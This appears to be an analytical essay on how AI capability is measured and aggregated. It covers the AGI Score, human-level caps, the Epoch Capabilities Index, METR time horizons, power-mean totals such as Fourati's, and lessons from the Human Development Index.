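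Flexible tests also make it harder to compare scores from different graders. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to produce their own estimates and to disagree at times. Graders can easily disagree on some items, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural. If different people graded two models, a gap of two or three points may come more from differences between the graders than between the models.

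### "Halfway to AGI"

People can easily read a percentage as distance travelled. Khoja and Hiscott write in their essay's subtitle that the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI". ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028") likewise reported that GPT-5 had reached only about half the standard.

The score shows only that GPT-5 earned 57 of the 100 available points. The other 43 may not take a similar amount of time or effort, because some points are much harder to earn than others. GPT-5 gained ten points largely because it could handle images and sound, which the graded version of GPT-4 could not. Earning the ten points for memory storage may require a new method of learning.

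Khoja and Hiscott do take this into account in the body of the essay. They go through the missing abilities and judge that ordinary research and engineering can probably supply all of them except lasting memory, which they think needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

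A straight line through the two published scores happens to give a similar date. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, and at that rate a model would reach 95% around September 2028. I don't think this adds much support to the forecast, because the line doesn't reflect that neither model has earned any points for memory storage. A model can lose only five points and still reach 95%, so it would need at least five for memory storage.

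Khoja's target is sensible for the same reason. A system can score 57% on a simple sum despite a major weakness, but a score near the top of the scale leaves little room for one.

### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and nobody else appears to have published an AGI Score for a 2026 model. In a later note on the essay by Khoja and Hiscott, Khoja writes that the latest models have made him more confident in his forecast, without giving new scores.

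An up-to-date score would be useful because claims about AGI have become bolder. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* compares that claim with the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Astra scored 99.9% with supporting software specific to OpenAI and 62.7% with a neutral version of that software. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, says even a perfect result would not prove that a system is an AGI.

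The AGI Score would give such a result very little weight. The closest item is a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, and a system passes if it makes fewer than 15 errors. GPT-5 got no credit for this item, and GPT-6 Astra would gain one point if it passed. By comparison, remembering what someone said a couple of days earlier is worth up to ten points.

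## Counting performance above human level

A cap at human level hides the differences between systems that pass it, as it did with Agent57 and MEME in the Atari games. It would do the same on FrontierMath. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, 40 exceptional mathematics undergraduates and specialists collectively solved 35% of a set of FrontierMath problems in four and a half hours with internet access. If that were the human baseline, a model that solved 36% of the problems would get the same capped score as one that solved 98%, even though the gap between them is larger than the gap between the first model and one that solved nothing.

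The human score of 35% depends on who took part, how long they had and what they could look up, and a longer session would probably have raised it. Human level is one point on a scale of mathematical difficulty that continues well past it, so anyone who wants to know how much a system can do has good reason to count performance above that level.

Counting performance above human level properly requires a scale with no built-in maximum and tasks hard enough to place systems on it. Removing the cap on normalised scores is not enough. If people score 90% on a test and random guessing scores 0%, no system can have a normalised score above 1.11, because no system can score more than 100%. Burden also points out that two systems that both score 99% may still differ in ability if the test is poor at separating high performers.

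### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

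Suppose the slope is 1 and two models have abilities 2 and 4 units above a benchmark's difficulty. A second benchmark is 4 units harder.

| Model | Easier benchmark (difficulty 0) | Harder benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Ability 4 | 98% | 50% |

The models' scores differ by 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 38 points on the harder one, although the difference in ability is the same. That difference of 2 units multiplies the odds of success by about 7.4 on both benchmarks. On the easier one, the odds rise from about 7 to 1 to about 55 to 1, but the score rises by only 10 points because the weaker model already scores about 88%.

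Now suppose people perform as well as the first model. With zero as the floor, the second model has a normalised score of 1.11 on the easier benchmark and 4.2 on the harder one. A cap would reduce both to 1. Uncapped scores preserve the second model's lead over people, but the size of that lead depends on which test is used. On the ability scale, the second model is 2 units above people on either test.

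Ho and colleagues estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes from the scores alone. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A program starts with every ability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

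Researchers can compare models that were never given the same test, as long as overlapping tests connect them. Two early models might both score 0% on FrontierMath, and two recent ones might both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense. Benchmarks of intermediate difficulty connect the two pairs.

Only the differences between abilities and difficulties matter, because adding 5 to all of them would leave the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's ability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The calculation uses no human results, so human level has no special role in it.

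### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, maintains a public version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a composite of nearly 40 benchmarks, and the *Epoch Impact Report 2025* adds that each model needs scores on at least four. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

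The following models each had the highest score when they came out, on data from 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
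| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Scores can change slightly between editions, and Sol had 161 in the 1 September data. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, and the commentator Zvi writes in *AI #195* that they are level.

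Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, appeared. Among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the highest score rose by only 6 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models gives 165 for early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out with almost exactly that score. The line reaches 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new leading model.

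The index's uncertainty intervals are wide compared with the gaps between rival models. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro, but each score could easily be off by 3 points, so the index doesn't settle which model was better. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a statistical change that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

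### Placing people on the scale

An ability of 2.65 means little by itself. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the scale easier to interpret by adding groups of people to the data as though they were models. It took their scores from published studies and refitted the scale:

| Group | Published scores used | Ability | When leading models passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 3, mostly from online crowd workers | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
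| Skilled generalist | 4, including people with or studying for PhDs in other fields | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 3, mainly from PhD-level specialists | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2 | 2.97 | Not yet |
| Top performer | 2 | 4.53 | Forecast for October 2027 |

GPT-5 was the strongest model in the lab's data, with an ability of 2.81 on this version of the scale. Later models have probably surpassed the expert committee. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-5 are 23.5 points apart on the ECI and about 1.25 units apart on the lab's scale. That conversion would put GPT-6 Astra somewhat above 3.5, still well short of the top performers. The estimate is rough because it combines two separate fits.

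The lab warns that the human data are sparse and come from studies with very different participants, time limits and incentives. Some individual figures are also weak. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the skilled generalists scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the expert score is an estimate by the benchmark's creators.

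The top-performer group is based on the best player of the image-based test GeoBench and one three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist. Both scored 90%. The medallist answered questions from every level of the MATH collection, but the lab recorded the result under level 5, the hardest, which probably overstates the medallist's ability.

Ability estimates are also very sensitive to small changes in scores this close to 100%. With a slope of 1, a score of 95% instead of 90% would raise a person's estimated ability by about 0.75 units. That is more than a year of progress for the leading models, which Ho and colleagues found gain about 0.55 units a year. The lab's 95% interval for its forecast, May 2027 to March 2028, looks far too narrow for a target based on two scores.

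A deeper problem is that the scale ranks difficulty by how much AI models struggle. The lab left out 8 of the 38 benchmarks, keeping mainly technical and scientific ones. When it included all 38, average people scored above both the generalists and the domain experts. The crowd workers and volunteers had mostly taken tests that are easy for people but have been hard for AI, such as SimpleBench, on which nine ordinary people averaged 84%. The specialists had mostly taken difficult science tests. As a result, the ordinary people got a great deal of credit for common sense.

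When the lab added its own estimates of some missing scores, most of the expert groups moved above the average person, but the average person's ability still seemed too high. The lab expects that more data in the right places would probably fix the ranking. That may well work for ranking people, because someone who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can nearly always answer a common-sense question too. AI models that solve such problems often fail common-sense questions, so a single order of difficulty doesn't fit both people and models.

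The dates when models passed each group therefore apply only to technical tests. A reader of the lab's post objected that average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The lab replied that it was comparing scores on closed-ended questions, where leading models had outperformed real experts working under time limits. The lab does not claim that models can do those experts' jobs.

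### Rating each test case

*AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the difficulty of individual test cases instead of whole benchmarks. The method comes from chess, where a player gains rating points by winning and gains more for beating a stronger opponent. In AGI-Elo, the model's opponent is a test case. If the model does well, its rating rises and the test case's rating falls.

Chess ratings use the same kind of logistic curve as the ECI, in different units. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. Sun and colleagues use a version called Glicko, which also tracks the uncertainty in each rating. For image recognition, they simulated a million matches between 20 models and 5,000 pictures. They also applied the method to five other tasks, including writing code and planning a vehicle's motion.

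In an example from vehicle planning, the best AI system has a rating of 2041 and a human expert has 2252. Sun and colleagues also calculate the rating that a system would need to have a 99% chance of success on a hard case, which is 3071:

| Rating | Case rated 1099 | Case rated 1521 | Case rated 1875 | Case rated 2273 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI, 2041 | 99.4% | 94.7% | 76.0% | 17.2% |
| Human expert, 2252 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 93.0% | 46.7% |
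| 99% mastery, 3071 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The expert scores 211 points above the best AI but 819 points below near-complete mastery. If scores were capped at the expert's level, a system would get no credit for further improvement while it still failed more than half the time on the hardest of these cases. Such a cap would make little sense for tasks like driving, where a rare failure can kill someone.

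The example also offers success on 99% of hard cases as an alternative target to human level. This standard comes from the task, so it doesn't depend on which driver took the test. The choice of hard cases still matters, because including a few unusually difficult ones would raise the required rating.

AGI-Elo avoids one difficulty with the ECI by rating a system on each task separately. A system's high rating for recognising pictures does not raise its rating for driving. Anyone who wants a composite score still has to decide how to combine the ratings.

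### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes skilled people. It times them on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks and a smaller share of longer ones.

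METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR's later *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

Hours and minutes are easier to understand than points on an index, and the two measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known horizons to fit a formula for predicting them:

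horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

When tested on the remaining models, the formula had an R² of 0.85, so it accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The median R² among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For GPT-5's ability of 2.65, the formula predicts a horizon of about three hours. An increase of 0.55 units in ability, roughly a year's progress, makes the predicted horizon 7.6 times as long.

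This is useful evidence that the ability score reflects something beyond the tests behind it. Burden argues that a measure like this becomes trustworthy by predicting results elsewhere. However, the evidence is weaker than the R² suggests, because newer models are generally better at everything. Almost any two measures that improved over the same period would be strongly correlated, even if they reflected different abilities.

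Time horizons have no limit at human level in principle, but METR can measure them only with tasks that are long enough. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any task in the set. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", so the true figure could be slightly or far above 16 hours.

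Longer tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to prepare. A skilled person has to spend a month on a month-long task before METR can say how long it takes, and one person's time may not be typical. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Checking that forecast directly would require many tasks of that length.

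The time horizon has a second limit that would remain even with unlimited money. A task that no person can finish has no human completion time, so it can't appear on the scale. The time horizon can therefore measure far more work than anyone could do in a day, but not work beyond people's abilities. It also doesn't account for a system's speed. A model that finishes a task in a minute has the same horizon as one that needs a week, if the task takes people ten hours in both cases.

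### What a single ability score leaves out

The ECI has no cap, but it still allows strengths to offset weaknesses. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2. A model with an ability of 1 should score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. Another model scores 50% on both. If the difficulties are already known, the best fit also gives the second model an ability of 1, because its higher score on the hard benchmark exactly offsets its lower score on the easy one. Someone who saw only the two abilities would expect the models to perform the same on each benchmark.

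Ho and colleagues use a single number for simplicity, but write that it cannot really represent a model's abilities. They found clear exceptions to its predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions still had an average R² of 0.81, so a general ability score explains most of the variation in those results, though it describes any particular model much less well.

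The difference is large enough to change the order of the top models. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points on an index of mathematics benchmarks but 164 on one for software engineering. Fable 5.1, which is 2 points behind Astra overall, scores 167 on software engineering. Someone who used the main index to choose between them for writing software would pick Astra, the lower-scoring model for that work.

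The overall ranking therefore depends on which benchmarks it includes. Adding more mathematics tests would tend to raise Astra's score relative to Fable's, and adding more software tests would tend to lower it, even if neither model changed. Epoch also says it prioritizes testing leading models, so its scores for smaller ones are based on less evidence.

Difficulty estimates are least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, which matter most above human level. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results are all on the flat part of the curve, so it is hard to tell a very difficult benchmark from an extremely difficult one. Once some models succeed, the estimates become more reliable and may change a lot.

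A high position on the index also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Checking answers beyond human ability

An open-ended scale can distinguish systems above human level only while someone can supply harder tasks and mark the answers correctly. This is relatively easy in some fields. GSO-Bench, for example, tests how well a model can speed up software compared with an expert developer. A computer can check that the program still works and then time it, however fast it runs.

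When a model writes a mathematical proof in the programming language Lean, a computer can check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers, and that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. If the report holds up, the original version was far too long for a person to read, but a computer could still check it. People would still have to confirm that the statement being proved is the Riemann hypothesis, but that is a much smaller job than reading the proof.

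A single result like this is hard to place on a scale, though. If one system solves a problem that has defeated every other system and person, the problem's difficulty could be anywhere above the ability of the others. Researchers would need many such problems, with some successes and some failures on each, to estimate how far ahead the system is.

Much professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker. On PRBench Finance, one of the benchmarks in the Policy Lab's data, the human score of 79.6% is the rate at which experts agreed with each other. When a model disagrees with an expert, the model may be wrong, or the expert may have missed something. A scoring rule based on the expert's answer would mark the model down in both cases, so a model with better judgement than the experts could score lower than one that imitated them well.

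## Limiting how far strengths offset weaknesses

A cap limits how much one strength can add to a total, but strengths can still offset weaknesses. A system with no long-term memory but full marks in every other domain could get the same AGI Score, 90%, as one with nine out of ten points in every domain. To tell the two apart with a single number, researchers have to change how they average the domain scores.

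*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what conclusions test results can support, accepts that letting strengths offset weaknesses may be fine in an index that only describes results, but it is harder to defend when people read the total as evidence of general ability. Economists have had the same argument about ranking countries. According to *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026), Munda and Nardo pointed out that adding up scores treats every dimension as a full substitute for every other, and argued that a ranking shouldn't assume this where it is false.

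### The power mean

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies this argument to the AGI Score. The paper came out in October 2025, the same month as the score itself, and Fourati revised it in November. It keeps the ten domain scores and replaces the ordinary average with a power mean:

power mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each score, s, is a fraction of full marks. The formula raises every score to the power p, averages the results, then raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its value approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is based on the average of the scores' reciprocals. The reciprocal of 0.1 is 10, while the reciprocal of 0.9 is only about 1.1, so the low score affects the result much more. As p falls further, the result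 approaches the lowest score.

| Rule | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 0.10 | 0.50 |

If no domain score can exceed 100%, the mean under any of these rules reaches 100% only when every domain score does. Aguilera Briones accordingly reads the definition behind the AGI Score as requiring parity with an educated adult in every domain, which amounts to the minimum rule. The choice of p matters for systems that fall short. Depending on p, GPT-5 can appear to be more than halfway to 100% or to have barely started.

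Fourati rejects the minimum as a measure of progress because it ignores every improvement outside the weakest domain. He calls the geometric mean a "sweet spot", but his main measure is the average of the power means over all values of p from −1 to 1:

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

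He argues that weak domains should be penalised because mental abilities depend on each other. For example, reasoning relies on working memory, and learning relies on long-term memory. He also cites research on complex engineered systems, where the weakest component can limit the whole system.

This is a reasonable argument against a simple sum, but it doesn't lead to any particular value of p. Fourati also cites the correlations between people's mental abilities, but these don't show how much a given weakness limits a person. Scores on the parts of human intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales are also correlated, and they are still added together.

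A power mean with a low p can also count a weakness twice. Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematics requires reasoning as well as mathematical knowledge, so a system that reasons badly should already lose points in both domains. The power mean would then penalise it again for having two low scores. Determining how much a weak part limits a system's output requires evidence from actual work.

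### The number that replaces a zero

A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, however good the other scores are. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which also combines its scores with a geometric mean, treats this as a useful penalty for lopsided systems. Fourati instead replaces each zero with a small floor, 0.000001 on the 0 to 1 scale. He describes the floor as the lowest detectable ability and correctly says it is too small to affect the domain scores, but it has a large effect on their geometric mean.

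The current version of "A Definition of AGI" gives GPT-5 domain scores of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57%. With the scores as fractions and Fourati's floor in place of the zero, the geometric mean is about 15%. With a floor of 0.01, it is about 39%.

| Value used for memory storage | Geometric mean | Average over p from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 8% | 22% |
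| 0.000001 (Fourati's floor) | 15% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 31% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 36% |
| 0.1 (one point out of ten) | 49% | 48% |

Fourati's own figures are slightly higher, at 16% and 24%, because he used an earlier set of scores. That set gave GPT-5 50% for working memory instead of 40%, with an average of 58% and a geometric mean of 15.7%. The revision therefore makes little difference, while the choice of floor can more than double the geometric mean.

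The tests provide no basis for replacing a zero with a millionth rather than a hundredth, because a model gets a zero whether it narrowly misses every pass mark in a domain or has no ability at all. Treating the two cases alike makes little difference in a simple sum, where the uncounted ability could add at most a point or so. In a geometric mean, it can make the difference between 15% and 39%.

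The last row of the table shows what would happen if GPT-5 earned one point for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its average over p would rise from 23% to 48%, so its general ability would seem to have doubled because it passed one test.

Fourati simulates a larger improvement, in which only a future model's memory score changes, rising from 0% to 30%. He takes the resulting jump as a sign of how much one critical deficit holds back general intelligence. On the current scores, the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. But this calculation replaces the zero with a millionth, so it treats the model as if it had become 300,000 times better at storing memories. If it used a hundredth instead, the mean would rise from 39% to 54%.

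The range of p is also arbitrary. With Fourati's floor, GPT-5's power means are close to zero for nearly all negative values of p, so the negative half of the range adds less than one percentage point to the average. This is largely why the average is only 24%. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would give about 45%, and averaging from −2 to 1 would give about 16%.

### How many parts to average

The effect of a zero also depends on the number of scores. If five equally weighted scores are all 100%, replacing one with Fourati's floor reduces their geometric mean to 6%. The mean falls to 25% with ten scores and to 87% with a hundred. Someone could therefore soften the penalty by dividing the other abilities into more parts.

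In an example from Fourati's appendix, GPT-4 earned full marks in four areas of general knowledge (common sense, science, social science and history) and zero in the fifth, culture. The AGI Score gives it 80% for general knowledge, while Fourati's geometric mean gives it 6.3%. Raising the zero to a floor of 0.01 would give about 40%. It is hard to believe that a model with full marks in four of the five areas has only 6% of an educated adult's general knowledge.

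He finds similar drops in GPT-5's scores for reasoning, vision and sound, and argues that even 24% is an upper bound on its general competence. But those drops mostly come from the same floor, so they aren't separate evidence that the score is too high.

Sometimes the zero comes from the way researchers normalise the scores. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) combines three measures to rank organisations by how efficiently they use AI. On each measure where the organisations differ, the worst one gets zero, even if it is only slightly behind. When the index uses a geometric mean, it replaces that zero with 0.000000001. An organisation that came first on two measures and last on the third would therefore score 0.1%, compared with 67% under an ordinary average.

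"The Token Efficiency Index" sensibly suggests comparing the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean. The choice between them hardly matters if they produce similar rankings, but if the rankings differ a lot, evaluators should look for the weak result that caused the difference.

### Seventeen benchmarks without a zero

Fourati's second test avoids the problem of the floor. He applied the same method to 17 benchmarks that Google had published for Gemini 3 Pro and three other models. They cover subjects such as mathematics, software, reading charts and using long documents, and none of the models scored zero on any of them. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest power mean at every value of p and averaged 67%. The arithmetic and geometric means of the published scores are:

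| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.9% | 67.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.2% | 39.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.5% | 42.3% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 36.2% | 0.5% |

The rule changes the order of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of one benchmark, ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can understand what is on a computer screen. GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet scored 36.2%. Without that benchmark, GPT-5.1 would lead on both means. The changed order is useful to someone who wants a model to operate a computer, but much less useful to someone who wants help with mathematics.

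The test better supports limiting compensation than the AGI Score results do, because the differences come from measured scores. However, the size of the penalty still depends on very low results. Every model except Gemini 3 Pro scored between 0.5% and 1.6% on MathArena Apex, a set of hard competition problems. A geometric mean treats 1.0% as twice as good as 0.5%, even though very few correct answers could separate the two scores.

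The percentages also depend on what the benchmarks leave out. None of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers new information from one day to the next, the weakness that lowered GPT-5's score to 24%. Fourati warns that no such percentage can measure progress towards AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability.

### Agreement with other tests

Fourati also supports his measure with two difficult tests on which the models' scores were closer to his figures than to the AGI Score. The first is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and another version of GPT-5 scored about 10%, both closer to his figure of 24% than to the AGI Score of 58%.

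Newer models have since done far better on ARC-AGI-2. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports a score above 90% for GPT-5.6, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 90.4% for Claude Opus 5. If Fourati's measure still tracked ARC-AGI-2, these models would have to score around 90% on it too. A model with a zero in any domain could not reach that score, because even with full marks in the other nine, its average over p would be only 38%.

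These models may have earned some points for memory. But a score of 90% on Fourati's measure would require an AGI Score of at least 90%, since the arithmetic mean is never lower than the other means in his average. Success on visual puzzles is no reason to expect an AGI Score that high. More likely, the two numbers happened to be close in 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was new and hard.

Choosing a newer test could restore the match. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. But the agreement would then depend mainly on which edition of the test someone chose.

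The other comparison is with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. Fourati compares GPT-4's 7% with a score of about 6% on these tasks, but the 6% is GPT-4o's, a later model. It is also a harmonic mean, so it already penalises weak results. GPT-4o's arithmetic mean over the 23 tasks is about 23%, close to GPT-4's arithmetic mean of 27% on the AGI Score. The two tests therefore agree at least as well when both use the arithmetic mean.

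The 6% also depends on a floor. GPT-4o scored zero on two of the tasks, and "BIG-Bench Extra Hard" adds one percentage point to every score to avoid zeros. With Fourati's floor, GPT-4o's harmonic mean would be about 0.001%.

"BIG-Bench Extra Hard" uses the harmonic mean to reward models that are capable across the board, and this changes the ranking. DeepSeek R1 had a higher average over the tasks than Gemini 2.0 Flash (about 35% versus about 24%) but a lower harmonic mean (6.8% versus 9.8%). R1 scored zero on two tasks and 1.5% on a third.

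Some very low scores have causes other than poor reasoning. On several tasks, models wrote until their output degenerated and never gave a final answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two models with almost identical accuracy on the collection. Llama 3.3 70B had an accuracy of 20.3% and a harmonic mean of 8.7%, while Skywork-OR1 32B had an accuracy of 20.2% and a harmonic mean of 5.3%. The graders could find no answer in 4% of Llama's responses and 50% of Skywork's. A rule that gives more weight to low scores also gives more weight to whatever caused them, including problems with the length or format of an answer.

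### The cap and the exponent are separate choices

Fourati's measure has a cap because the AGI Score has one. Lowering p does not by itself stop a system from earning credit above human level. Suppose a system matches people in eight domains, scores 0.01 in memory and, with no cap, scores 100 times the human level in mathematics:

| Rule | Uncapped | Capped at human level |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10.80 | 0.90 |
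| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without a cap, the geometric mean gives this system exactly the human score, because being 100 times better at mathematics makes up for being 100 times worse at remembering. Removing the cap hardly changes the harmonic mean, because even an infinite score can only reduce a domain's reciprocal to zero. If the other nine domains were at human level, though, an infinite score in mathematics would still raise the harmonic mean from 1 to 1.11.

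Measuring distance to a human standard requires capping scores at human level for any value of p, unless the overall score is the minimum. Evaluators who want to count abilities beyond human level could leave scores uncapped and use a low p to discourage neglect of weak areas. For example, under a geometric mean with equal weights, an extra percentage point in a domain at 30% adds three times as much as one in a domain at 90%.

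A geometric mean also requires meaningful ratios between scores, because it treats a rise from one point to two as equal to a rise from five to ten. On the AGI Score, those points come from passing very different tests, and a system that doubles its points in a domain has not necessarily doubled its ability.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme has faced the same choices with its Human Development Index, published since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each scored from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum. These limits are currently 20 and 85 years for life expectancy and $100 and $75,000 for income. Income is measured on a logarithmic scale. Income above the maximum doesn't raise the score, so a country with $130,000 per person gets the same income score as one with $80,000.

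Before 2010, the index used an arithmetic mean and an income limit of $40,000. The 2010 revision switched to a geometric mean so that a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income. It also replaced the fixed upper limits with the highest values that any country had recorded. In 2014 the programme went back to fixed limits but kept the geometric mean.

Critics have objected to both kinds of upper limit. A fixed limit hides differences among rich countries. A limit based on the highest recorded value avoids this, but a new record in one country lowers the scores of all the others.

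The lower limit matters more under a geometric mean, as Zimbabwe's result in 2010 shows. Its income was about $176 per person and the lower limit that year was $163, so its income score was close to zero. It came last with an index of 0.14. With a lower limit of $100, it would have scored about 0.26.

The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the geometric mean greatly reduced the value the index places on longer life in poor countries compared with rich ones. With the current limits, for a country with an income of $500 per person and a life expectancy of 60, an arithmetic mean would treat one more year of life as equal to about $51 of extra annual income per person. A geometric mean treats it as equal to about $20, because a small rise in a very low income is a large proportional gain in the income score. In a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80, both rules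 value the extra year at a little over $5,000.

Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still rise on the index with a little economic growth. He accepted that the index should limit how far strengths offset weaknesses, but thought another formula could do this with fewer strange results. He also wanted the index's trade-offs made explicit. An equivalent statement for GPT-5 would be that, under a geometric mean with Fourati's floor, the first point for memory storage adds 33 percentage points to the total and the tenth adds less than one.

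## Reporting a profile instead of one number

Ravallion wanted an index to state its trade-offs openly. Another option is to publish a profile, meaning the separate results, and let the people who use it decide the trade-offs. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing a profile alongside the AGI Score. GPT-5's total is 57%, but its domain scores range from 0% to 100%, and only auditory processing, at 60%, is close to the total.

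Other researchers are more doubtful about totals. Some want evidence for each use of one, and others leave the total out altogether.

### When a total can support a claim

In *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, Brett Reynolds gives three conditions a total score should meet before anyone reads it as a measure of general ability. Its parts should share a scale, the trade-offs it permits should be acceptable, and the result should extend to the claim being made.

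Rescaling two tests to run from 0 to 1 doesn't put them on a shared scale. A gain of 0.05 might take a slight improvement on a law test but a major advance on a mathematics test. Even when the tests are weighted equally, the one with the wider spread of results has more influence on the ranking. If models score between 0.20 and 0.90 in law but between 0.80 and 0.85 in mathematics, their ranking by average score depends almost entirely on law.

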